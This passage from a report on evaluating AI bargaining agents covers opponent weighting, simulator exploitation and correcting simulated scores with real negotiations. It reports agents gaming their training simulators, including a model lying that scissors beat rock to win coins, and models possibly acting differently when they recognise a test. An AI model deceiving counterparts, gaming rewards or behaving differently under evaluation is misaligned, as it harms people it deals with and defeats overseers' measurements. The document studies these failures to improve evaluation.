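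*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require choosing a single Nash equilibrium. It allows the two sides' choices to be coordinated and finds the most stable arrangement, in which a side loses the most by ignoring the coordination. With only Hard and Soft, a shared coin toss would decide which side is Hard, and each side would average 0.45. A side that ignored the coin would average 0.40 by always using Hard and 0.35 by always using Soft, so Hard is rated −0.05 and Soft −0.10. These ratings are always unique, but strangers haggling over a van have no shared coin. A principal also can't tell from the ratings how much a policy would earn.

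### Duplicated and missing policies

Equilibrium weighting was designed partly to keep duplicates from changing the results. Adding a copy of Hard to the original example lowers the newcomer's equal-weight average from 0.41 to 0.28 and moves the newcomer from first to last, although the copy tests nothing new. At equilibrium, the two copies split the two-thirds weight that Hard had alone, so every regret stays the same.

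Balduzzi and colleagues prove that duplicates don't affect Nash averaging in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The proof doesn't cover negotiations, because both sides lose when they fail to agree. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) show in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that duplicates can affect the result through the rule for choosing an equilibrium. If a table has one copy of policy A and nine of policy B, spreading the weight evenly over the ten entries puts 90% on B. A method that starts from that mix may end up at a different equilibrium than it would without the copies. Liu, Gemp and colleagues propose a measure of evenness that counts near-identical policies as one.

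They also simulated what happens when developers keep submitting whichever new model gets the highest rating. The models gradually specialised in skills the test over-represented when ratings were based on averages, but remained more varied under equilibrium ratings. A benchmark for negotiators could similarly affect the delegates people build.

Missing policies are a harder problem because they get no weight. Suppose nobody included a fourth policy that earns 0.25 against Hard and 0.45 against Soft. It would earn 0.32 against the mix of Hard and Soft, more than the 0.30 that either of them gets, so that mix would no longer be an equilibrium once the fourth policy was included.

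The usual remedy is to search for a policy that does better against the current mix, add it to the table, find the new equilibrium and repeat. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) does this with prompts for language models that trade fruit or schedule meetings. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains new policies to check its solutions, and considers it highly unlikely that the possible strategies in its bargaining game are fully covered. The equilibrium is more credible when the search stops finding improvements, but as in worst-case testing, a failed search is inconclusive.

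### People who don't choose like the model

Equilibrium weighting assumes that principals know the scores and choose the best policy. Many won't have seen the table, and some will choose by price or brand. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, mention quantal response equilibrium as an alternative that models approximately rational behaviour. People choose better policies more often, but not always. With two policies,

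share choosing Hard = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(Hard's score − Soft's score) ÷ τ))

where τ measures how imprecisely people choose. If τ is close to zero, the share is close to the equilibrium's 67%. If τ is 0.1, it is about 57%, and the newcomer's regret against that mix is only 0.003. As τ grows, the share approaches 50%, which is equal weighting. This makes the assumption of rationality adjustable, but the evaluator needs data on real choices to set τ.

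AI agents don't necessarily solve this problem. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) calls it naive to expect language models to converge on equilibrium play as their reasoning improves. Li and Wellman also concede that an evaluator who has reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure regret against those opponents instead.

The table also covers only matches between programs, while the delegate may negotiate with people. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, acknowledge that matches among models don't test human counterparts, who may behave in qualitatively different ways. In the chip game studied by Qian and colleagues, for instance, people mostly proposed even swaps, while GPT-4o made generous offers. A person might also refuse a lopsided offer that a Soft program accepts. If people refused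 Hard's demands more often, Hard's 0.70 would be too high, and the equilibrium calculated from it would be wrong too. Better methods for choosing an equilibrium can't correct this, because the error is in the scores.

### Which question each weighting answers

In the original example, the best policy depends on how the evaluator weights Hard and Soft opponents:

| Weights | Question | Best policy |
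| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | How well does the policy do on average against this list of opponents? | Newcomer (0.41) |
| Forecast, here 60% Hard | How much should this principal expect to earn? | Hard (0.34) |
| Equilibrium | How well would it do if everyone chose sensibly from this table? | Hard and Soft (0.30 each) |
| Worst case in the table | How little could it earn on average against one of these opponents? | Soft (0.20) |

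Only the forecast estimates the expected outcome for a particular principal, so the evaluator should base the choice on it whenever there is reasonable evidence about the market. The forecast doesn't have to be precise. The newcomer is best if fewer than 56% of opponents are Hard, Hard is best between 56% and 67%, and Soft is best above 67%. A principal who is confident that most sellers are Soft can choose the newcomer without knowing the exact share.

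Equilibrium weights are most useful where principals can easily compare and switch delegates, as companies might when their AI agents negotiate with each other every week. Even then, Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as its data, and that it takes control away from users who may have good reason to prefer other weights. Private van sellers don't choose a bargaining style by comparing how well each one performs, so the van buyer's principal has little reason to use equilibrium weights.

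Worst-case results work better as a safety check than as a ranking. If the principal chose Soft for its worst-case result of 0.20, they would get 0.30 less in every negotiation with a Soft opponent than if they had chosen the newcomer. But if a search finds a seller who can talk the delegate into paying $10,500 for the van, the principal should want that fixed, no matter how rare such sellers are.

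## When a policy wins by exploiting the simulator

A buyer that practises against one simulated van seller may learn to open low, concede slowly and hide the most it will pay, which should help with most sellers. It may also learn that this seller takes $500 off whenever the buyer writes "final offer". Both habits raise the buyer's score in the simulation, but the phrase won't help if real sellers ignore it. Simulator exploitation means raising the score through behaviour that works on the simulated counterpart but would not work on real ones.

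It is easy to confuse with skill at reading an opponent. A delegate that notices a seller is in a hurry, and waits, is doing what a good human buyer would do, and it will stop waiting when it meets a seller with plenty of time. The practical test is whether the gain survives a change of counterpart. Some counterparts are tougher on everyone, so the evaluator needs a baseline policy for comparison:

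share of the lead retained = lead over the baseline with the new counterpart ÷ lead with the old one

If the delegate earns 0.60 with the old seller and 0.45 with a new one, its score has dropped by a quarter. But if the baseline earns 0.40 and 0.30 with the same sellers, the delegate has kept 75% of its lead over the baseline. If both earn 0.30 with the new seller, the lead was specific to the old one.

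Whether a trick counts as exploiting the simulator also depends on whom the delegate will meet. A trick that works only on one company's language model is exploitation if the real sellers are people, but if they all use that model, it earns real money, at least until the company updates the model.

### Luck in picking the winner

Luck also inflates a winning score. If an evaluator tests 20 equally good policies and each score has a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.037 (1.87 standard errors) too high on average. Four times as many runs per policy cut this bias to 0.019, and rerunning the winner on new scenarios removes it.

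Neither remedy works on exploitation. Suppose the 20 policies would all earn the same with real sellers, but the simulator favours some and penalises others, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The winner's average overstatement is then:

| Runs per policy | Standard error | Luck alone | Luck and simulator error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.067 |
| 4 times as many | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.059 |
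| 100 times as many | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.056 |

A wider search makes this worse. The best of 1,000 such policies would look about 0.10 too good even with unlimited runs, because the search has more chances to find a policy that the simulator scores too highly. Training by trial and error searches even more policies, and it moves towards whatever the simulator rewards.

### Making the counterpart break its own limit

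The most direct way for a policy to exploit a simulated seller is to get it to accept a price it was told to refuse. In the study of bilateral trade by Bergemann and colleagues, five language models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each pairing included 200 products for which the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price was acceptable to both. With OpenAI's o3 as the buyer, sellers agreed to a loss-making price in 5.0% of these negotiations on average, compared with 0.4% for the next most successful buyer.

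The result depended heavily on the seller. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%, but o3 never did when selling to itself. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never sold at a loss to the other four buyers. An evaluator who had tested these two sellers only against those buyers would have concluded that they kept to their limits.

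A careless scoring formula can give such mistakes a perfect score. Suppose the van seller's floor is $10,500, the buyer's limit is $10,000, and the delegate talks the seller down to $9,500. If the formula divides the buyer's $500 gain by the absolute difference between the two limits, the score is 500 ÷ 500 = 1, the same as for a perfect negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this by computing surplus share only for deals within both limits.

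Liu and colleagues use the absolute distance, but their software intercepts any reply in which the seller would sell below cost.

This guard blocks only deals that break the seller's limit. If a seller drops to exactly its floor because the buyer typed a particular sentence, the software lets the deal through. Counting the blocked deals is also useful, because a policy that triggers far more of them than its rivals is probably exploiting a weakness in the seller model, even if those deals don't go through.

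### Words that work on one model

A predictable simulator is easier to exploit, as Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *LOGIGEN* with customer-service agents that change bookings and orders. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model against a simulated customer played by DeepSeek-V3.2, once with the customer's temperature at 0.1 and once at 1.0. At 0.1, the customer tends to answer similar messages similarly.

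The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards during training, and earned them sooner. Zeng and colleagues tested successive versions of both agents on a separate benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On shop tasks, the first agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its training reward stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or kept improving, and eventually overtook it.

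When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the same benchmark, the first agent's score didn't fall. This rules out a general collapse in training and suggests habits that suited one simulated customer. But the evidence of lost ability comes from a second language model, so the experiment can't show which agent real customers would have preferred.

A test on another counterpart after 600 steps would not yet have shown the fall, so the evaluator should repeat the test throughout training. The advice on sampling error also involves a trade-off, because a counterpart at low temperature makes comparisons less noisy but gives the delegate a narrower range of behavior to learn.

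Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found a more blatant trick in a bargaining game. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each, then propose how many coins to take. After the round, both see the hands and the proposals.

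A small Qwen model was trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain at the large one's expense. In some conversations it claimed that scissors beat rock, and argued that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this, but a person who knows rock-paper-scissors would not.

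Piche and colleagues then repeated the training against an opponent that cooperates with fair players and punishes greedy ones. This time the learner ended up cooperating, because cheating no longer worked. A test population should therefore include counterparts that remember a false claim and respond to it.

### Waiting for the clock

A buyer can also exploit timing by waiting for the last round if it knows that the price falls as the deadline nears, as it did with the scripted sellers. A language-model seller may also lower its price near the deadline if its instructions mention one. Liu and colleagues told both sides that they had six turns, in training and in testing, so we can't tell from their results how much the buyer relied on that number.

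A simulator with a fixed deadline can rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose that in simulation a patient policy waits until round 10 and gets a surplus share of 0.90, while a quicker one settles in round 3 for 0.50. If real sellers have a 10% chance of selling the van to someone else after each round, the patient policy reaches round 10 only 39% of the time and averages 0.35, while the quicker one averages 0.41. Drawing the deadline at random and letting some simulated sellers leave early make waiting for the deadline much less profitable.

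### Thirty thousand negotiations with the same seller

Liu and colleagues give the fullest account of a negotiator learning against a language model. The buyer and seller both started as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only the buyer was trained. In each training step, the buyer negotiated for 64 products eight times each, for a total of 512 negotiations, and training reinforced the behavior that earned more than the other attempts on the same product. Over 60 steps, the buyer went through about 30,000 negotiations with the same unchanging seller.

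The buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

| Training steps | Opening offer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–12 | Drops from close to the budget to far below it | The buyer gets better prices |
| 12–20 | Reaches an extreme low | Talks drag on, the seller often leaves, and the reward stalls |
| 20–30 | Rises slightly and settles | Deals recover |
| 30–60 | Drops again | About 90% of talks still succeed, after longer conversations |

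Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. By then the buyer could open very low without losing the deal, because it had learned to keep the seller talking. But the curves would look the same if the buyer had merely found out which sentences move this seller. To tell the two apart, they replaced the seller with GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never met. These are the average rewards on products the buyer hadn't seen:

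| Buyer | Training seller | GPT-5.4 as seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.766 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.013 | −0.274 |

The new seller was tougher on both buyers, nearly halving the trained buyer's score and GPT-5.4's. The trained buyer's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 0.36 to 0.23, about 62% of its original size. As a ratio, the lead grew slightly, from 1.9 times GPT-5.4's reward to 2.2 times. On either measure, most of the advantage can't have depended on quirks of the training seller.

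The last row helps show what transferred. With the new seller, the buyer obeyed its budget as reliably as before and kept 91% of its improvement over the untrained model. Much of that improvement came from obeying the budget, because the untrained model overspent in 10% of negotiations with the old seller and 32% with the new one, losing 1 point each time. Without those penalties, the improvement was about 0.65 with the old seller and 0.36 with the new one, so the buyer kept a little over half of it.

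The one clear loss was in the trained buyer's deal rate, which fell from 92% with the old seller to 75% with the new one. A principal who badly needs the item might therefore prefer GPT-5.4, whose deal rate barely changed.

#### How much depended on an agreeable seller

Simulated customers tend to be too cooperative, and a trained buyer could exploit a seller with the same fault. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a short description of a difficult personality to the original seller's instructions.

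| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No set personality | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Stubborn | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The trained buyer's lead was as large with a rude seller as with the accommodating one, but only a third as large with a stubborn one. A few sentences in the seller's instructions can therefore account for most of the lead. The drop doesn't prove that the buyer was exploiting the simulator, because a seller who refuses nearly every offer leaves little for any buyer to win. Nobody knows how closely real sellers resemble the accommodating one.

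### When a fixed opponent teaches the wrong lesson

Training against one opponent doesn't always lead to exploitation. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself, and then by trial and error against GPT-4.1. They kept GPT-4.1 fixed to give the models a stable target and to prevent the two sides from drifting together into a strange way of playing. They then tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had never faced.

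The table gives the smaller model's average surplus share as a buyer, counting completed deals only.

| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 22% | 11% |
| After imitation | 41% | 36% |
| After trial and error | 20% | 12% |

Imitation helped against both opponents. Trial and error then erased the gain, even against GPT-4.1, which the model was practising with, so the model can't have been exploiting it very well. Instead, it learned to close deals. As a seller negotiating with GPT-4.1, the larger model reached agreement only 49% of the time after imitation, but 99% after trial and error.

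The scoring rule explains this. A deal within the limits earned a positive reward for surplus, while walking away and signing at a loss both earned zero. The model therefore had a reason to sign more often and little reason to avoid losses. When no sensible deal existed, the smaller model sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4.0% of negotiations and to o3-mini in 6.5%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar opponent made these losses more frequent, but the difference is ten deals in 400 and could be chance.

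They still warn that a single training opponent risks teaching strategies that work only on that opponent. They recommend training against several models, or against earlier versions of the learner. A training environment can also leave out things other than opponents. The freight carrier that had practised without rivals lost most of its jobs once shippers were scarce.

### Another language model is not a person

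GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 come from different companies, but both were trained on large amounts of text and then trained to be helpful. If they share a weakness, a delegate that exploits it will pass the test whichever model simulates the counterpart.

An experiment on writing assistants shows how badly simulated gains can mislead. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model and varied only the simulated user. One user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same language model after extra training on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

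With the role-playing user, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Next, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side. They chose the assistant trained with the role-player over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. They chose the assistant trained with the more realistic user over the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

Testing with a different simulator would have partly exposed the problem. Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants with another simulated user, trained on a separate set of real messages. The assistant trained with the role-player scored 73.0 and the one trained with the realistic user scored 82.8, so this test ranked them correctly. But the untrained assistant scored only 61.1, which means the test also showed a 12-point gain for the role-player's assistant that people didn't notice.

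Part of the reason may be that the same two language models graded the conversations in training and in this test. An assistant that had learned to score well with those graders would keep that advantage with any user. A price negotiation needs no grader, but a policy could likewise exploit anything else that stays the same when the counterpart changes, such as the deadline, the format of the offers or the instructions. Writing help also differs from bargaining because the user loses nothing when the assistant does well.

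People may react to a hard bargainer in ways that no language model in these tests did. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer opened at $10 for a cologne with a list price of $70. The simulated seller, which was instructed to reach a deal, made a counter-offer, but a person might have stopped replying. Qian and colleagues conclude from their chip-trading game that people seem to follow "unwritten" rules of fairness, and a $10 opening could easily break one.

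People may also behave differently when they know that the buyer is a machine. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played classic economic games and showed less trust, cooperation and fairness when they knew that the other player was a language model.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that AI agents could outperform people at running a simulated vending business in which bots played the customers, but did much worse with real customers. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs built the simulation, mainly blames the strange situations that arose when human customers could talk to the agent.

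### Checks on a suspicious lead

Several changes to the test can help show where a delegate's lead comes from, but none is conclusive alone, because each can also shrink a legitimate lead.

| Change | What a smaller lead suggests | Another possible reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New scenarios, same counterpart | The winner was lucky | The new scenarios are harder for this policy |
| Held-out counterparts | The delegate learned one opponent's habits | The new ones leave less to win |
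| A different underlying model | The delegate relied on quirks of the old model | The new model bargains harder |
| A scripted replacement | The lead came from the delegate's words | Honest persuasion can't work on a script |
| No free text from the delegate | The same | The same |

The developer sets aside held-out counterparts before training begins. They should behave differently from the counterparts used in training. A stubborn script such as Tough is useful because no phrase can change its position. A developer who keeps whichever version of the delegate scores best against the held-out counterparts is, in effect, training on them, and will need new ones for the final test.

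Changing the model behind the simulated counterpart is usually easy. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) trained a buyer on negotiations with deceptive sellers, using models from the GPT and Gemini families, then tested it against a DeepSeek seller in nine kinds of situation. The buyer consistently did better than a standard prompting method. This success is more convincing because both the seller and the situation changed, but a failure would have been harder to trace to either change.

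The evaluator removes the free text by forwarding only the delegate's offers to the seller, which the same language model still plays. If the delegate leads the baseline by 0.20 with messages and by 0.02 without them, nearly all of its lead comes from what it writes. The messages could be good persuasion rather than an exploit of the simulator, so someone has to read them.

The best runs to examine first are those in which the delegate beat the baseline by the most. In each, the evaluator finds the seller's largest concession and reads what the delegate wrote just before it. A sentence such as "as we agreed earlier, $8,400", when nobody had agreed to anything, could explain the concession. To test this, the evaluator can rerun the simulation from that turn without the sentence. If the concession disappears, the next step is to try the sentence on a different model and, if possible, on a few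 people.

These comparisons need more runs than ordinary ones because both leads have sampling error. If each lead has an independent standard error of 0.03, a fall from 0.20 to 0.15 could easily be chance.

### A delegate that recognises the test

A delegate might also bargain differently because it can tell that the negotiation isn't real. It might bluff more freely if it assumes nobody can lose money, or follow the rules more carefully if it assumes somebody is checking.

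*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that recognising an evaluation can change a model's behaviour, possibly even when the model never mentions it. Searching the transcripts for remarks about tests could therefore miss the problem. Asking the model afterwards isn't reliable either, because its answer doesn't show whether it recognised the test at the time.

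It is uncertain how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. But in a talk on Andon Labs' simulated shop, which AI Engineer (2026) summarises, Petersson described an agent whose awareness of the simulation had become part of its business decisions.

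Switching to another simulated seller may not help, because the cues that reveal a test are often in the setting. Liu and colleagues' buyer had to call the cologne "beauty_29" and knew that the talks would last six turns. An evaluator can rewrite such instructions to resemble those for an ordinary purchase, rerun the same scenarios, and compare how often the delegate bluffs, breaks its limit or walks away. A large difference would mean that the original scores partly reflect the artificial setting. If there is no difference, the delegate may still have recognised the test from a cue the evaluator left in.

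## Checking simulated scores against real negotiations

Swapping one simulated seller for another can expose a delegate that exploits a simulator, but it can't show what the delegate would earn from real sellers. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their 451-person study that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator. The evaluator therefore needs some real negotiations, and the number depends on what the simulation is meant to show.

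Suppose delegate A averages 0.64 in simulation and delegate B averages 0.55, while with real sellers they would average 0.50 and 0.43. The simulation overstates both scores but ranks the delegates correctly. Now suppose A's developer rewrites A's instructions, and A's average rises to 0.70 in simulation and 0.52 with real sellers. The simulation correctly shows an improvement, but the simulated gain is three times the real one.

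A principal choosing between A and B needs only the ranking, but one deciding whether to use a delegate at all needs the score. A developer mostly needs to know whether each change is an improvement, which is also a ranking, of the new version against the old one. That ranking is less reliable if the developer used the simulator to find the change, because the search favours changes that the simulator overrates.

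### Rankings that carried over to people

The most direct test in bargaining predates modern language models. Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, took two research programs, KBAgent and QOAgent, and had them negotiate both with people and with programs that students had written. They used the job and tobacco-treaty scenarios described earlier. These are the average scores:

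| Role | KBAgent against programs | QOAgent against programs | KBAgent against people | QOAgent against people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer | 437.7 | 466.1 | 472.8 | 417.4 |
| Job candidate | 415.8 | 396.8 | 482.7 | 397.8 |
| Britain | 720.0 | 663.4 | 620.5 | 384.9 |
| Zimbabwe | −14.5 | −36.5 | 181.8 | 35.3 |

KBAgent did better than QOAgent with people in all four roles, and tests against the student programs gave the same order in three of them. The scores against the programs were far from the scores against people. QOAgent earned 663 as Britain against the programs and 385 against people, but when playing Zimbabwe both agents scored much higher against people, so no single adjustment would have corrected the scores. KBAgent's lead as Britain was also much smaller against the programs, at 57 points compared with 236 against people.

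Lin and colleagues also compared each research program with the average participant in the same role, and added a third research program that played a board game about trading coloured chips. In 10 of the 11 comparisons, the research program's result was on the same side of the average with people as with student programs. But the research programs did better than people in 9 of the 11, so always predicting a win would have been nearly as accurate.

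The people in the study were current or former computer science students, and students had also written the programs, so the two groups were probably more alike than a program and a van seller would be. Lin and colleagues claim only that the ranking of negotiators carries over to people, not the size of the gaps between their scores. They recommend testing against such programs before testing with people, not instead of it.

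A study of search engines found a similar split between ranking and score. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, had a simulated user rate the results of 12 search systems and compared the ranking with one based on expert judgments. On three sets of conversations, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91. A value of 0.66 means that about 83% of pairs of systems were in the same order. But when a language model also wrote the search queries, it inflated one system's score from 0.02 with real users' queries to 0.15, which would be enough to change a decision about whether to release the system.

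The ranking was also less reliable for systems of similar quality. Among the six closest systems in the first set, the correlation fell to 0.33, which could easily be due to chance. The same problem probably affects negotiators, and it matters because evaluators most need help comparing delegates that are nearly equal. The rank correlation of 0.90 in TERMS-Bench doesn't show otherwise, because both of its rankings came from the same script.

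### How small errors add up

A simulator that is nearly right at every turn can still be far off by the end of a negotiation. To see how far, suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that we measure the difference between a real and a simulated seller by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities of taking each action. For example, at some point a real seller might have a 27% chance of accepting, a 60% chance of making a counter-offer and a 13% chance of leaving. If the simulated seller's probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%, the total variation is (0.03 + 0 + 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.03. Assume that the total variation never exceeds e, whatever has happened in the talks so far.

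Now imagine a real and a simulated negotiation running side by side with the same delegate. As long as the two conversations are identical, the delegate makes the same moves in both. We can also pair the sellers' random choices so that their replies match with a probability of at least 1 − e. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) lists this kind of pairing, called a coupling, among the standard facts about total variation. The conversations therefore stay identical for all K turns with a probability of at least (1 − e)^K. If they do, the scores are equal, and if they don't, the scores differ by at most 1. This gives

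difference between the expected scores ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^K

With e = 0.03 and K = 10, the limit is 0.26.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) applies the same reasoning to sequential decisions in general. Older bounds added up the errors, which here would give 10 × 0.03 = 0.30 and, in a long enough negotiation, a limit above 1. The paper also constructs a case that reaches its bound exactly. In a bargaining version of that case, the real seller never leaves and the delegate always scores 1. The simulated seller has a 3% chance of leaving at every turn, and the delegate scores 0 if that happens. Over 10 turns, the delegate therefore averages 0.97^10 = 0.74 in simulation.

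The limit of 0.26 is a worst case because it assumes that every error lowers the delegate's simulated score by as much as possible. A simulated seller who words a refusal differently from the real one may still settle at much the same price. If the final scores of conversations that diverge differ by at most 0.2 on average, the limit drops to about 0.05. Errors that raise the score also offset errors that lower it.

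Even so, the bound can't guarantee much, because the measured differences between real and simulated users are too large. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted users' messages into new requests, refinements, feedback and clarifications. The total variation between real users and a language model told to act as a user was 0.34 to 0.46. Training the model on real messages reduced it to 0.07, but over ten turns even 0.07 allows an error of up to 0.52. These figures compare the overall mix of messages, so the difference at a given point in a conversation could be larger. To guarantee an error below 0.05 over ten turns, the total variation would have to stay below about 0.005 at every turn.

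*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a matching rule for rankings. If every candidate's simulated score is within ε of its real score, the candidate with the highest simulated score is the best one whenever the best candidate's real lead exceeds 2ε. Otherwise, the chosen candidate's real score is at most 2ε below the best. With ε = 0.26, the lead would have to exceed 0.52, which is too much to expect in most comparisons. The factor of 2 allows for a simulator that overrates one candidate and underrates the other. If it misjudges both in the same direction by similar amounts, a much smaller lead is enough to rank them correctly. This may be how the student programs could misjudge scores by more than 200 points and still get most of the order right.

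### Correcting simulated scores with real ones

Instead of relying on a bound, the evaluator can measure the simulator's error on a small sample and remove it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robots that handle objects. They give each real trial a simulated twin with the same starting conditions, and calculate

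corrected score = average of the simulated runs + average of (real score − score of its simulated twin)

Suppose 2,000 simulated runs of the van delegate average 0.64. In 50 real negotiations the delegate averages 0.52, and the simulated twins of those 50 average 0.66. The simulator overstates the score by 0.14, so the corrected score is 0.64 − 0.14 = 0.50. This is a little below the real average of 0.52 because the 50 real cases were probably slightly easier than usual, as their twins' higher average suggests.

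If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the simulated scores one of 0.30, then

standard error = √(0.25² ÷ 50 + 0.30² ÷ 2,000) = 0.036

The 50 real cases alone would give a standard error of 0.30 ÷ √50 = 0.042. Reaching 0.036 without a simulator would take about 70 real negotiations, so the simulator saves about 20. Badithela and colleagues report a similar saving, of 20 to 25% of their real trials.

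Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 real cases. Even with unlimited simulated runs instead of 2,000, the standard error would fall only to 0.035. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) describes the same limit in robotics, where simulated data is easy to generate but real data is scarce.

The correction improves precision only if real and simulated scores tend to rise and fall together. The figures above imply a correlation of about 0.65 between a real negotiation and its twin. If it were below 0.5, the paired differences would vary more than the real scores do, and the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ:

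corrected score = real average + λ × (average of the simulated runs − average of the twins)

Setting λ to 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. With enough data to choose λ well, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the real cases alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.64, which gives a score of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.032.

Twins are harder to build for bargaining than for robots. The twin of a real van seller should have the same reservation value as the seller, but the evaluator rarely knows that value. The evaluator can match the visible details, such as the van, the asking price and the deadline, and draw the reservation value from a plausible range. They also need a score that doesn't depend on the seller's reservation value, such as the buyer's saving as a fraction of the buyer's own reservation value. In a paid experiment,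 the researchers assign the reservation values, which solves both problems, but the sellers are then people playing a role.

The real cases should be a random sample of the negotiations the delegate will face. If only friendly sellers agree to take part, the corrected score will be too high. The correction also applies only to the delegate that negotiated those cases. Another delegate that exploits the simulator may need 0.25 taken off its score instead of 0.14, so the evaluator should collect real cases for every finalist.

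Vaccaro and Curhan recommend a similar combination for negotiation research, using smaller samples of people to correct the results of large experiments between AI agents. They present no data on how well it works.

#### Errors that cancel

A correct average can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a delegate scores 0.80 in simulation and 0.70 in reality when the zone of agreement is wide, and 0.30 in simulation and 0.40 in reality when it is narrow. If both kinds of scenario are equally common, the two averages are 0.55 and the simulator looks perfect. Seshadri and colleagues therefore group tasks by difficulty and calculate

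calibration error = sum over groups of (weight of the group × absolute gap between real and simulated success)

In the example, this is 0.10. *MIMESIS* (2026) applied the same measure to simulated customers and reported 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.069 for a much smaller model trained to imitate users. It also points out that a simulator can copy people's writing style without being as difficult to deal with as they are. Similarly, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that the most lifelike simulator wasn't always the best at reproducing how conversations ended. These results come from customer service, but the evaluator can apply the same measure to bargaining by grouping scenarios by deadline or by the delegate's limit.

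### Reweighting old negotiations

A company that has used a delegate for a year may have thousands of logged negotiations with real sellers. Simply replaying them with a new delegate doesn't work, as explained earlier, but the evaluator can sometimes reweight them, counting a negotiation more heavily if the new delegate is more likely than the old one to have made the same moves:

weight = product over turns of (new delegate's probability of the logged move ÷ old delegate's probability of it)

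estimate = average of (weight × score)

Suppose the old and new delegates differ only in their opening offers. The old one opened at $8,400 half the time and averaged a surplus share of 0.40 in those negotiations. It opened at $8,800 the other half and averaged 0.24. The new one would open at $8,400 three-quarters of the time and at $8,800 the rest. Negotiations that opened at $8,400 therefore get a weight of 0.75 ÷ 0.50 = 1.5, and those that opened at $8,800 get 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5. The estimate for the new delegate is 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the old one. This estimate has no simulator error because every reply came from a real seller.

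The weights become very uneven when the delegates differ at every turn, because the ratios multiply. A transcript with a ratio of 1.5 at each of six turns gets a weight of 1.5⁶ = 11.4, while one with a ratio of 0.5 at each turn gets 0.016. If the two ratios are equally common in the logs, transcripts with a weight of 11.4 make up 1.6% of the logs but 18% of the total weight. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 logged negotiations then give an estimate about as precise as 260 equally weighted ones would, or about 107 if there are ten turns.

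Ordinary language makes this much worse. If the new model is only 10% more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 50-word message, the ratio for that message is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The evaluator could calculate the ratios from the offers alone, but that assumes changes in wording don't affect the seller. Many hosted models also don't provide the probabilities needed for the calculation.

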